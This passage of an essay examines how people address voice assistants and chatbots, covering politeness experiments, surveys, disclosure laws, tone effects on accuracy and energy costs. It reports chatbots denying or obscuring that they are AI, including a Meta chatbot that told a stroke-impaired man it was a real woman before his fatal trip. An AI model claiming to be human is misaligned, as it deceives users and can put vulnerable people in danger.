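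American telephone companies had used the same method when they threatened to disconnect customers who swore at operators. Unlike Eliza, the operators were people, so customers could see whom the rule protected, and in many towns customers had no other telephone company to switch to. Someone who dislikes being corrected by a smart speaker can turn the setting off or buy a different speaker. That is probably why companies included praise for politeness in their products, while rebukes for rudeness were mostly limited to laboratory studies.

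### Politeness in the wake word

Williams and colleagues looked for a method that needed neither praise nor rebukes. They noted that "please" isn't always polite. Research on written requests had found that readers rate a request as less polite, on average, when it begins with "please", because a command usually follows. Indirect requests, such as "Could you bring me a coffee?", are a more reliable sign of politeness in English. The researchers thought that "Excuse me, Pepper" would lead more naturally into an indirect request than "Hey Pepper" would.

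In the experiment, a humanoid robot called Pepper took orders in a pretend restaurant. Thirty students each gave it four orders. Half had to begin with "Hey Pepper" and half with "Excuse me Pepper". Students who said "Hey Pepper" made an average of 2.33 indirect requests each, compared with 3.73 for those who said "Excuse me Pepper".

The standard deviations of the scores (2.02 and 1.03) imply that almost everyone phrased either all their orders indirectly or hardly any. In the "Excuse me" group, the figures fit 14 people who always ordered indirectly and one who never did. In the "Hey" group, a little over half seem to have ordered indirectly nearly every time. The whole difference between the groups therefore comes from about six people, who might have spoken the same way with either phrase.

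The study's Bayes factor was 2.49, meaning that the results were about two and a half times as likely if the wake word made a difference as if it did not. Researchers usually call anything below 3 weak evidence. People in both groups rarely said "please", averaging 0.20 and 0.27 uses each across the four orders, and the data could not show whether the wake word affected this. Williams and colleagues nevertheless recommended "Excuse me" to designers who wanted politer users.

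Two of the same researchers took part in a larger test, which did not support the recommendation. In *Fresh Start*, Wen, Hanson and colleagues (2023) had 69 people pass ten food orders to Pepper and, after each one, tell a human colleague where to deliver it. They added a third wake word, "Pepper, please", which resembles what companies had been encouraging. Participants could speak to the human colleagues as they liked.

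| Wake word | Indirect requests to the robot | "Please" to the human colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Hey Pepper" | 68% | 14% |
| "Excuse me Pepper" | 74% | 29% |
| "Pepper, please" | 27% | 46% |

The results were about three times as likely if "Excuse me" and "Hey" had the same effect on requests to the robot as if they had different effects. This is one of the few attempts to improve manners towards machines that have been properly tested and shown no benefit, though the evidence is only moderate.

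Requiring people to say "Pepper, please" had two opposite effects. They mostly followed the phrase with a command, as Williams and colleagues had predicted. Counting indirect requests may make these commands look ruder than they sounded, since "Pepper, please tell the kitchen to make a cheeseburger" is hardly offensive. But they also said "please" to their human colleagues about three times as often as the "Hey" group did. The Bayes factor for that comparison was 7, but only 2.4 when the researchers compared all three groups.

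People can carry a word they have to say to a machine into what they say to a person. But these participants turned to the person seconds after saying it, in a task that took five to seven minutes, so they were probably repeating a word that was fresh in their minds. Nobody checked whether they still said "please" more often after the task. Their other manners did not change, and between 74% and 86% of requests to the human colleagues were indirect whichever wake word people used. In an earlier, typed version of the experiment, the wake word had seemed to affect these requests as well, but Wen and colleagues suspect that some of its participants didn't believe the human colleagues were human.

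### How assistants answered insults

Other critics were more concerned about what assistants said back. In February 2017 a Quartz reporter published the results of weeks spent directing sexual insults and demands at Siri, Alexa, Cortana (Microsoft's assistant) and Google Home. According to Quartz's *Amazon's Alexa is now a feminist*, Alexa answered two of the insults with "well, thanks for the feedback" and replied to "you're hot" with "that's nice of you to say". Siri's answer to one sexist insult had been "I'd blush if I could" since 2011.

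The team behind Cortana had already considered the precedent it might set, and its remark quoted in the Quartz article is among the clearest statements of the case for early intervention that any company has made. The team said it did not want Cortana to be subservient in a way that would reinforce a bad social pattern, and that it could "lay the groundwork for what comes after us". When Quartz asked Microsoft for comment, a spokesperson said only that the company did not want to perpetuate harassment.

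Amazon told Quartz that it had given Alexa a "disengagement mode" that spring (*Apple and Amazon are under fire for Siri and Alexa's responses*). In this mode, Alexa answered sexually explicit questions with "I'm not going to respond to that" or a remark that it was unclear what the user had hoped would happen. The company said it wanted to avoid perpetuating negative stereotypes of women.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, took up the criticism in a May 2019 report named after Siri's reply. According to UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, UNESCO's explanation was that hardly any women worked on the teams that built these products. UNESCO argued that people who give orders all day to an obliging female voice will come to expect the same of women. Futurism says that Apple changed Siri's answer to a version of "I don't know how to respond to that" only after UNESCO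 sent the company a draft of the report in April. UNESCO probably deserves some credit for that change, but not for Amazon's, which came two years earlier.

In both cases the product changed quickly and at little cost. It is much harder to say whether users became less abusive. Robin Labs, which made an assistant for drivers, had counted at least 5% of its interactions as sexually explicit. Amazon and Apple could have published the equivalent share from before and after they rewrote the replies, but neither appears to have done so.

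The best evidence comes from a 2021 study by Haojun Li, Dilara Soylu and Christopher Manning at Stanford University. Members of the public chatted with the university's experimental bot through their own Alexa devices. When someone was offensive, the bot gave one of several kinds of reply, and the researchers recorded whether the person was offensive again. After the kind of evasive answer that commercial assistants used, 92% were offensive again. The most successful reply, which changed the subject and addressed the person by name if they had given one, reduced this to 43%.

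A reply can therefore change what an abusive user does next. The test doesn't show that the effect outlasts the conversation, and it gives little support to Amazon's and Apple's replies. "I'm not going to respond to that" is firmer than "thanks for the feedback", but it doesn't introduce a new subject. Li and colleagues also found that hitting back at users worked less well than an empathetic answer. UNESCO had wanted assistants to condemn harassment with replies such as "that is not appropriate". Such replies might still be right, particularly in front of children, even if they aren't the best way to make an abuser stop.

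### Female voices

UNESCO also complained that most assistants spoke with a female voice unless the user changed it. In a 2018 survey by the software company LivePerson, 85% of respondents knew that assistants usually sounded female, but 53% had never considered why. The Week's *How smart speaker AIs such as Alexa and Siri reinforce gender bias* lists UNESCO's remedies, which included letting people choose a voice when they set up a device and offering one that was neither male nor female.

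Apple adopted the first of these two years later. With an update to the iPhone's software on 26 April 2021, Apple (2021) announced that Siri "no longer has a default voice" and that people would choose one when they first set up a device. The Conversation's *Apple's Siri is no longer a woman by default* reports that the change applied to American English, with two male and two female voices on offer. People who had already set up their phones did not have to choose, so many of them presumably kept the voice they had.

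Apple has not said which voices people picked, and those figures would show only which voices people prefer. Testing UNESCO's argument would require comparing how people treat women after regularly using assistants with different voices.

Google created almost exactly those conditions. In 2019 it began randomly giving new Assistant users in nine markets, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, either a traditionally male or a traditionally female voice, with equal odds. Because the assignment was random, Google could have compared how the two groups spoke to the Assistant without worrying that ruder people had preferred one voice. Outside researchers could have surveyed both groups about their attitudes to women. If anyone made either comparison, it has attracted no attention.

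Small experiments suggest that an assistant's voice makes some difference. Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues (2021) played assistants' voices to 234 people online. The listeners attributed stereotypically male and female traits to the voices, but trusted a voice of ambiguous gender as much as the others. Amama Mahmood and Chien-Ming Huang (2024) watched 40 people use an assistant that made mistakes, and found that men interrupted it more often than women did, regardless of its voice. If that holds more widely, some of the rudeness that critics attributed to female voices would continue with male ones.

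### Machines that say what they are

UNESCO also thought companies should have to make assistants announce that they were not human. A year earlier, on 8 May 2018, Google had played recordings of a system called Duplex telephoning a hair salon and a restaurant. The synthetic voice said "um" and "mm-hmm", and neither employee seemed to realise it was a machine. Many commentators called this deceptive, and within days Google promised that Duplex would identify itself.

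When Google let reporters try the system that summer, it began calls by saying that it was Google's automated booking service and that it was recording the call. Bell had once asked telephone users to begin similarly, by saying who was calling. Owners of Google's Pixel phones in some American states got the feature later that year. In 2019, Google told The New York Times that a person in a call centre started about a quarter of the calls and that a person stepped in during about 15% of the rest, so a restaurant could not assume that every smooth caller from Google was a machine.

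Google has kept the announcement. Its 2025 service that calls businesses to ask about prices also begins each call by saying that the caller is an automated system from Google. Conditions for an early intervention were much easier than those Bell faced with "hello", because critics objected before Google released its earlier product and one company controlled every call.

California's legislature passed a law on bot disclosure in the same year as the Duplex demonstration, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. It forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the conversation and so sell them something or influence their vote. This is narrower than a duty for bots to identify themselves, which is how many people describe the law. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. A bot that hid its nature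 but told the truth about its product might well be legal, and ordinary telephone calls like Duplex's would fall outside the law because they aren't online.

### What disclosure costs

A business has a reason not to disclose that it uses bots if customers dislike dealing with machines. Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong, Zheng Fang and Zhe Qu (2019) tested this with more than 6,200 customers of a financial company in Asia. They randomly assigned each customer to receive a sales call about a loan from a person, a bot that identified itself, or a bot that did not.

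Bots that did not disclose that they were bots sold as much as the company's proficient workers and four times as much as its inexperienced ones. When the bots identified themselves at the start, purchases fell by 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were also curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the bot and its script were the same.

For etiquette, the curtness matters as much as the lost sales, because a rule that requires machines to disclose what they are may make people less polite to them. Participants in Tey and colleagues' studies were similarly more demanding when they knew that "Alex" was an AI. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2019, in a game where two players could cooperate or cheat. Bots were better than human players at persuading people to cooperate, but lost that advantage when people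 knew they were playing with a bot.

The loss may be smaller now. Even in Luo's experiment, customers with more experience of AI reacted less badly, and far more people have that experience today. Sales calls are also easy to hang up on. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) studied some 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. A recruitment firm randomly assigned them to a human interviewer, an AI voice or a choice between the two. The AI told applicants what it was, and only about 5% ended the interview because of it. Of those who could choose, 78% chose the AI. Disclosure clearly doesn't always cause a drop as large as 80%, but people may still mind talking to an AI. These applicants wanted a job and may have hoped for a quicker or fairer interview.

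### Present duties, and who obeys them

The European Union now has the broadest rule. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that, no later than the first interaction, people know they are dealing with an AI. This does not apply where it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

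The United States has no general federal duty. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under an existing law on robocalls. Most such calls therefore need the recipient's consent, but the ruling did not oblige the caller to say that the voice was AI. States have made their own rules:

- Utah has required businesses since 2024 to disclose a chatbot when a customer asks. It narrowed the law a year later, so that the customer has to ask clearly, and licensed professionals have to volunteer the information only in sensitive dealings.
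- Maine has required disclosure since 2025 where a bot used in trade might mislead a reasonable consumer.
- New York has required companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to give a notice at the start and every three hours of continued use since November 2025.
- California added its own rule for companion chatbots in January 2026. Operators must give a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the bot was human, and must remind users they know to be children every three hours.

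Luo's result suggests roughly how much enforcement disclosure laws need. Suppose 1,000 undisclosed chats produce 100 sales at a profit of $10 each, and disclosure would reduce these to 20. Hiding the bot is then worth $800, or 80 cents a chat. California can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of its 2018 law. If a court counted every chat separately and imposed the maximum, a one in 3,000 chance of a fine would be enough to make concealment unprofitable. But someone would have to look for violations, and there is little visible sign that anyone has. No one has published a count of undisclosed bots in California before and after the law, so we don't know whether it has worked.

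Most of the evidence on compliance concerns what bots say when someone asks whether they are human. David Gros, Yu Li and Zhou Yu (2021) collected more than 2,500 ways of asking "Are you a robot?" and tried them on Alexa, Google Assistant and a research chatbot. All three often failed to confirm that they were not human. In many cases the assistants had probably not understood the question rather than lied, but the user still did not get an answer.

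Newer systems can interpret the question correctly, but some still give a misleading answer when their instructions assign them a human role. In a 2025 audit, Alex Diep told 16 freely available language models to act as professionals such as a neurosurgeon or a financial adviser, then asked where their expertise came from. Depending on the model, between 2.8% and 73.6% of answers disclosed that it was an AI. A company therefore cannot rely on the model alone to comply with the law, though it may still comply by labelling the chatbot on its website. Article 50 has applied for only four months, which is too short for reliable figures from Europe.

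A label may not be enough either. In August 2025 Reuters reported the death of a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose thinking had been impaired by a stroke. He had been messaging "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later. The conversation had begun with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts had pushed the notice off the screen.

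## How people address chatbots, and whether a habit has settled

In June 2019 the Pew Research Center asked Americans who owned a smart speaker whether they said "please" to it. Of these owners, 54% said they did at least occasionally, including 19% who said they did frequently. Pollsters have since asked chatbot users similar questions, with headline figures ranging from 23% to 86%.

Many of these figures come from companies looking for publicity. Talker Research ran a survey in 2024 for Talker News. Future, which publishes technology websites, surveyed people in the United States and Britain for TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* YouGov wrote up its own 17-country survey as an article for news outlets to run, and KTVZ, a local American broadcaster, published it as *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*. Ipsos published a British survey in *Nearly one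 in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*.

*Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports results that the greeting-card company Moonpig released in February 2026. TripleTen, which sells technology courses, paid for a poll of office workers, which the Miami Herald published. The latest British figure comes from the headline of a TechRadar article, *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026).

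| Date | Source | Who answered | What they said they did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Pew | US smart-speaker owners | Say "please" at least occasionally | 54% |
| June 2024 | Talker Research | 2,000 Americans | Are polite: "hello", "please", "thank you" | 44% |
| December 2024 | Future | AI users among 510 Americans | Are polite | 67% |
| December 2024 | Future | AI users among 518 Britons | Are polite | 71% |
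| June–July 2025 | YouGov | Over 12,000 AI users in 17 countries | Regularly say "please" or "thank you" | 43% |
| July 2025 | Ipsos | AI users among 2,189 Britons aged 16–75 | "Always" or "sometimes" use polite language | 67% |
| February 2026 | Moonpig | 1,500 UK adults | Thank AI tools for answering | 23% |
| 2026 | TripleTen | 2,000 US office workers who use AI | Use "please" and "thank you" | 86% |
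| 2026 | TripleTen | The same workers | Do so every time | 27% |
| November 2026 | Moore | Britons | Say "please" or "thank you" | 70% |

The wording of the question can explain most of this range. A headline writer could truthfully call 86% or 27% of TripleTen's respondents polite, depending on whether the count included everyone who used polite words or only those who always did.

Moonpig's 23% is a share of all adults, including those who never use AI. In Future's survey, 45% of the British respondents used AI. If that was still true when Moonpig asked, about half of British users thanked their AI tools, but if 70% of adults were using AI by then, only about a third of users did. The numbers also don't clearly support the claim that Britons thank AI more than colleagues, since 49% said they always thanked a colleague for making them a cup of tea.

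Three British figures of 71%, 67% and 70% within two years are weak evidence of a stable custom, because the first two measure different things. TechRadar describes Future's 71% as people who are always polite, whereas Ipsos's 67% includes people who are polite only sometimes. The 70% could use either definition.

Future is the only one of these pollsters known to have repeated its question, which it did after three months. The share of AI users who said they were polite to it rose by 3 points in the United States and 11 in Britain. But the later survey included only about 260 American and 230 British AI users, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 6 points. If the earlier survey was the same size, the change between the two has a margin of 8 or 9 points, so the American rise could easily be chance. The British rise is harder to dismiss, though three months is a short time for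 a custom to change that much.

Even a survey that repeated earlier questions exactly would now reach a different mix of chatbot users. According to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), Pew found that 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, so at least about a third of the users were new. Suppose 60% of the existing users and 80% of the new ones were polite. The share of polite users would rise from 60% to about 67% even if no one's manners had changed.

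### What people actually type

Conversation logs show much less courtesy than the surveys do. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compares real users with language models told to act as users. It classes the real users' language as polite in 4.71% of cases, neutral in 95.15% and impolite in 0.14%. The simulated users were always polite, which made them a poor guide to how people talk to software.

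Survey respondents may still have been honest despite these figures. Someone who begins with "please" and then sends nine bare follow-up questions may sincerely say they are regularly polite, even though only one in ten of their messages is. Researchers also differ on what counts as blunt. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* classed the user's tone as blunt in most conversations, but may have included much that would be neutral by the other study's standard. Both studies still suggest that a typical message to an AI is a plain request.

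*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customers' messages to human agents with messages to chatbots based on language models. An AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality, and 5.3% higher for grammar. The two sets of messages were equally informative and clear, and expressed emotion equally strongly, so customers seem to have given chatbots the same content with less courtesy.

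Zhang and Yu did not assign customers at random, and people who reach a human agent may have different problems from people who stay with a chatbot. They also scored politeness and formality together, so a friendly but casual message could score low. Still, the difference fits earlier research. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) reviews studies suggesting that people reserve softened, indirect requests for humans.

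Surveys and logs also differ on swearing. In 2024 only 7% of Talker Research's respondents said they were sometimes impolite to AI. A later survey by Tidio, a company that sells customer-service chatbots, found that most people had sworn at a chatbot at least once (TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*). Many of those who had sworn were also polite, often in the same conversation.

The largest count comes from the company Searchable, which analysed messages that Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. The Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal reports a sample of 8 million voluntarily shared messages. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that 33% of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot within the year, and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words were derogatory.

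The 33% figure makes rudeness seem more common than it is. If every message has a one in 1,000 chance of containing an insult, someone who sends 400 messages in a year has a 33% chance of insulting the chatbot at least once, and someone who sends 2,000 has an 86% chance. The share who have ever sworn will therefore grow as people use chatbots more, even if nobody becomes ruder. The rate per 10,000 words doesn't rise just because people send more messages, so it would be the better number to follow from year to year.

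Searchable also found that 52% of the abusive messages came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, given a wrong or invented answer or misunderstood a request, according to the Taiwanese report *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026). Another 8% came after it had refused a request or lectured the user. Similarly, telephone customers in 1900 mostly swore at operators when they couldn't get the connection they wanted. Chatbot users aged 35 to 44 swore more than those aged 18 to 24, which doesn't support the idea that young people are learning to be abusive.

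### Why users say they are polite

In Talker Research's 2024 survey, 68% of the people who were polite to AI explained it with "it's just my way". That sounds like a habit they formed with people. Twenty-nine percent felt that everyone deserved good manners, human or not.

Among polite Americans in Future's survey, 82% said it was simply nice to say "please" and "thank you", and 18% said they were being careful in case of an AI uprising. Respondents seem to have had only these two explanations to choose from, because the percentages add up to 100. A longer list would probably have attracted other answers, and the uprising answer may be mostly a joke. Of the Americans who weren't polite, about two-fifths saw no point in it and the rest wanted to be brief. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* has matching figures and adds that the share who skipped courtesy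 for efficiency had grown from 15% to 20%. The shares of polite and deliberately brief users could both increase because fewer people said AI was unworthy of manners.

Office workers in TripleTen's poll gave different reasons for being polite to AI. One, quoted by Talker Research, said, "I don't want to train myself to be rude even to a robot". Experiments have supported this worry about spillover only over short periods. Another worker thought an AI was more likely to respond correctly to "please".

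Many people believe that being polite to a chatbot improves its answers. Ipsos found that 36% thought politeness made a helpful answer more likely, 32% that it made answers more detailed and 30% that it made them more accurate. In the same survey, 64% disagreed that AI could feel emotion, so believing that a chatbot has feelings is not the only reason to be polite to it.

### Whether courtesy improves the answers

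If politeness noticeably improved a chatbot's answers, users would have a reason to stay polite regardless of what other people did. Controlled tests mostly show differences of a few percentage points, with politeness helping in some tests and hurting in others. An executive at the software company Botify claimed a larger effect, telling TechRadar that polite prompts could improve performance by up to 30%.

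The early tests used models that few people would choose today. In 2024 Ziqi Yin and colleagues tried eight levels of politeness on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models, in English, Chinese and Japanese. Rude prompts often produced worse results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that exaggerated politeness brought no reliable benefit and that the best level varied with language and culture.

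Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found the opposite with ChatGPT-4o. They rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, from very polite to very rude. Accuracy was 80.8% with the very polite wording and 84.8% with the very rude wording. This is weak support for advising people to insult chatbots, because 4 points on a 50-question test amount to two questions. Repeating the test can show that the difference is stable for those questions, but not that it would appear with others.

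*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) covers GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The models scored higher with neutral or very polite prompts than with very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, but few of the differences were statistically significant. Those that were included a 3.11-point advantage for neutral over very rude prompts on philosophy questions and a 1.93-point difference for Llama on professional law. Tone had little effect on Gemini.

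*Mind Your Tone* (2026), a later paper with almost the same title as Dobariya and Kumar's, reports 76.47% accuracy for the rudest of its eight tones and 75.82% for the politest, a difference of less than one percentage point. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when the prompt contained a threat. A newer version of a model can therefore react differently to tone, and a user who had learned which tone works best might have to relearn it after an update.

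*No Universal Courtesy* (2026) scores written answers on eight measures of quality, rather than testing multiple-choice accuracy, using 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. The researchers gave each prompt to five models under three conditions that varied the earlier conversation, which produced 22,500 answers. They found no single level of politeness that suited every language and model.

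These experiments also compare extremes, including threats, while most users are only deciding whether to add "please". The effect of that one word is likely to be even smaller. If courtesy raised accuracy from 80% to 82%, a user would need to ask about 6,000 questions politely and another 6,000 without courtesy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Users could not learn this from everyday use, so the belief that "please" works must come mostly from articles, other people or the experience of asking humans.

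In Searchable's data, chatbots solved the problem in 24% of cases where the user was insulting and 35% where the user was not. This gap is not good evidence of a much larger benefit from avoiding insults, because people mostly swore after something had already gone wrong. The insulting users would have had harder problems on average, so a gap could appear even if the chatbot ignored their language. A fair comparison would start from the same failed answer and randomly vary whether the next message contained an insult.

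### Do individual users change?

The best evidence on how users change with experience comes from *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), which followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The study excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so that most of the sample would be beginners. It measured how people wrote and what they asked for, but not how polite they were.

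Individual users changed very little. Their messages, judged by sentence length, became 6% to 10% more complex over their recorded history. The change across the whole population was about three times larger, and the differences between light and heavy users about ten times larger. People who became heavy users already wrote differently in their first conversations. The population changed mainly because new users arrived with different habits, as happened on the beer-review site.

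Hicke and Tomlinson also cite research by Zhu and colleagues, who found that people's patterns of expression formed within their first three to five conversations. If those patterns include saying "please", a frequent user would settle into a way of addressing chatbots within days. That is much faster than the 66 days in the best-known study of health habits, but that study measured how long a behavior took to become automatic, and someone can repeat the same wording from the start before it is automatic.

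Zhu and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for sharing what they wrote. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how users phrase their requests, also uses it. WildChat is a weak source for studying how people's habits of addressing chatbots develop. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of its users had only one conversation and about 99% had fewer than ten. Users also knew that others would read their messages, which might have made them more polite. And because WildChat identifies people by their internet address, two members of a household can be counted as one person.

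Better records now exist in Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for which 73,852 Americans shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Its first reports cover subjects such as health and politics. A monthly count of "please" and "thank you" for each person would show whether users become less polite with experience. No survey has yet been able to show this.

### Agreement between countries and within them

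YouGov's survey is the only one in the table in which people in many countries answered the same question. In the United Arab Emirates, 55.5% regularly said "please" or "thank you", the highest share, followed by 54.1% in Mexico and 50.2% in India (Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025)). In Denmark, Sweden and the United States, more than 40% rarely or never did.

Some of this difference probably comes from how people speak to one another. Danish has no single everyday word equivalent to "please", so Danes can make polite requests without one. Americans also use "please" less than the British do. Lynne Murphy and Rachele De Felice (2019) compared requests in workplace emails and found the word about twice as often in the British ones. A low score in YouGov's survey may therefore mean that people treat the chatbot much as they would a colleague.

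Whether men or women are more polite to AI varies by country. American women were 14 percentage points more likely than American men to be polite to it. In Sweden, 40% of men were polite compared with 27% of women, and in Singapore there was almost no gap.

Across the 17 countries, 18% of users always used polite words with chatbots, 17% never did, and the rest fell in between, according to KTVZ. Answers are much more lopsided when a courtesy is settled. In Moonpig's survey, 80% of British adults said they always or often thanked someone who held a door open for them, and 79% said the same about a delivery driver. Thanking a chatbot looks more like thanking a pet, which 35% of pet owners said they always or often did when the animal obeyed a command.

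### Whether anyone minds

Politeness to chatbots is a social norm only if some people mind when others leave it out. In 2024, 48% of Talker Research's respondents said AI deserved to be spoken to politely, while 27% agreed that it was fine to be rude to AI because it has no feelings. Men were more likely than women to agree that rudeness was fine (34% to 20%). Two years later, 64% of the office workers in TripleTen's poll thought it important to show AI common courtesy. TripleTen polled only people who used AI, so the two results don't show that opinion has changed.

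The pollsters did not ask in either poll what people would think of a friend who typed bare commands. Someone can believe that AI deserves courtesy without minding how others treat it, or may believe it deserves none and still feel uneasy watching a colleague scream at a laptop. The pollsters also did not ask Bicchieri's question, whether a polite user would stay polite after learning that nobody else was. The large share who said "it's just my way" suggests that many would.

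Anthropic began forbidding sustained, needless abuse of its Claude models in November 2026, but users who obey the company's rule may not hold one another to it. Most users also write to chatbots alone, so nobody is there to disapprove and they gain nothing by matching other people.

Many regular users have probably settled into their own way of addressing chatbots, although the evidence for this comes from other features of their writing. These habits differ between users. A bare request is the most common form in the logs. It doesn't seem to offend many people, and "please" doesn't seem to embarrass anyone, so the two habits can coexist indefinitely.

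## Rules now being set for talking to AI, and the case for acting early

Users have not settled on one way of addressing chatbots, but institutions have begun to tell them how. In June 2026 a United Nations research institute recommended shorter prompts, and one of its researchers singled out "please" as wasteful. In September a British government website told civil servants that they needn't thank a chatbot. In October Anthropic announced that it would forbid cruelty to its Claude models.

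A user could follow all of this advice by leaving out "thank you" and never being cruel, but the reasons behind it are harder to reconcile. The energy advice is based on the view that courtesy wastes electricity, while the reason for Anthropic's rule is that the way people speak to a machine might matter.

### The electricity in a "please"

In April 2025 a user of the social network X wondered how much OpenAI had spent on electricity because people say "please" and "thank you" to its models. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, answered "tens of millions of dollars well spent" and added "you never know". OpenAI has not published a calculation behind the figure.

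Altman's figure for the cost of courtesy is hard to believe as a yearly electricity bill. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ChatGPT's text prompts use about 383 GWh a year, assuming 2.5 billion prompts a day at 0.42 Wh each. At 8 cents per kWh, a plausible price for a large American customer, that electricity would cost about $31 million. Courtesy would have to account for about two-thirds of the electricity to cost even $20 million. Altman may have included the cost of hardware, or he may have been joking.

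Aczel and colleagues wrote their report for the UN University's Institute for Water, Environment and Health, and news coverage soon linked it to politeness. Euronews (2026) quoted one of the researchers saying that an extra "please" can make "a huge difference". 王's *联合国报告：使用AI时不必过度客套* (2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, said the report had found that people could save 87 to 98 GWh a year by cutting polite words.

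The estimate in the report is about something else. It comes from a box on a possible "concise mode" for ChatGPT, which Aczel and colleagues call an illustrative scenario. They suppose that this mode would reduce the number of tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes) by 30%, and so reduce the energy per prompt by 25%. With 16 billion prompts a week, the yearly saving would be

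16 billion × 52 × 0.42 Wh × 0.25 ≈ 87 GWh

With 18 billion prompts a week, it would be 98 GWh. The 30% and 25% figures are assumptions, and the box doesn't cover politeness. Most tokens in a typical exchange are in the answer, so a concise mode would save energy mainly by making the chatbot write less.

"Please" is usually a single token. If an average exchange contains 500 tokens, including the answer, and each token uses the same amount of energy, the word uses about 0.0008 Wh. Adding it to every ChatGPT prompt would use about 0.8 GWh a year, less than 1% of the saving the newspaper attributed to dropping courtesies.

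Kaveh Madani, one of the report's researchers, told the press that shorter prompts can also lead to shorter answers. Adding "please" could therefore use more energy than calculated here. But even if the word made every answer five tokens longer, the total would be under 5 GWh.

Sending a separate "thank you" message uses more energy than adding "please" to a prompt because the chatbot has to write another reply. If the message used as much energy as an average prompt, it would use as much as adding "please" 500 times, although replies to thanks are usually short. Dropping the final "thank you" would therefore save more energy than dropping "please".

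Even 98 GWh, divided among ChatGPT's 700 million users, is only 0.14 kWh each per year, roughly enough to boil a kettle once. By the report's figures, one complex AI-generated video can use as much electricity as nearly 1,000 average text prompts. TechRepublic's *UNESCO Report Warns of AI’s Soaring Energy Use* describes experiments in which smaller, specialised models cut energy use by up to 90% without losing accuracy. Madani also said he wasn't asking anyone to be rude, only to avoid pointless chat and dependence on AI.

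The energy argument may also become outdated, as the argument for four-line email signatures did once people no longer paid for their connection by the minute. Aczel and colleagues expect more efficient models to encourage more use, so AI's total electricity use could rise even if each prompt needs less. That is a reason to limit how much people use AI, but it has little to do with whether they say "please".

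### Guidance that lasted about a week

The Government Digital Service's draft advice for British civil servants, *Using AI ethically and sustainably*, recommended using as few prompts as possible and added, "you don't need to say thankyou". This was more sensible than a warning against "please", because thanking a chatbot usually takes an extra message. The draft only gave staff permission to leave out the thanks, but the headline of Haslam's *UK government tells staff to stop thanking AI chatbots* (2026), published on 28 September, makes the advice sound like an order.

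The rest of the page discouraged unnecessary use of AI, advising staff to consider whether a spreadsheet or search engine would do and to choose the smallest suitable model. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, objected to this emphasis. He said that the environment and running costs mattered, but so did getting the public sector to use AI more. *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (Koopman, 2026) reports that by 1 October the government had replaced the advice with a version that concentrates on checking the AI's output and protecting sensitive information.

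The advice about thanks was therefore a by-product of a disagreement over how much civil servants should use AI. Narayan's explanation did not mention courtesy, and nobody had time to find out whether staff had followed the draft. AT&T also stopped discouraging long calls when its managers decided they wanted more of them, but this took about half a century.

### A chatbot that can end the conversation

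On 15 August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. Under the conditions quoted in SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026), Claude was to end a chat as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user had failed, or at the user's request. It was not to do so if someone might be in immediate danger of harming themselves or others. Users could not continue a chat Claude had ended, but *Anthropic’s Claude can now end ‘persistently harmful or abusive’ conversations* (2025) explains that they could start a new one or edit and retry an earlier message.

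Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) turned this limit into a rule for users. The company announced it on 8 October, and it took effect on 12 November. The *Usage Policy* now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic says the rule applies only in extreme cases, when users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, disagreement, dark fiction, testing and research are exempt.

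These exemptions probably cover most of the abuse in ordinary conversations. In Searchable's data, the abuse mostly followed a mistake or a refusal, which Anthropic would presumably treat as a cause of ordinary frustration.

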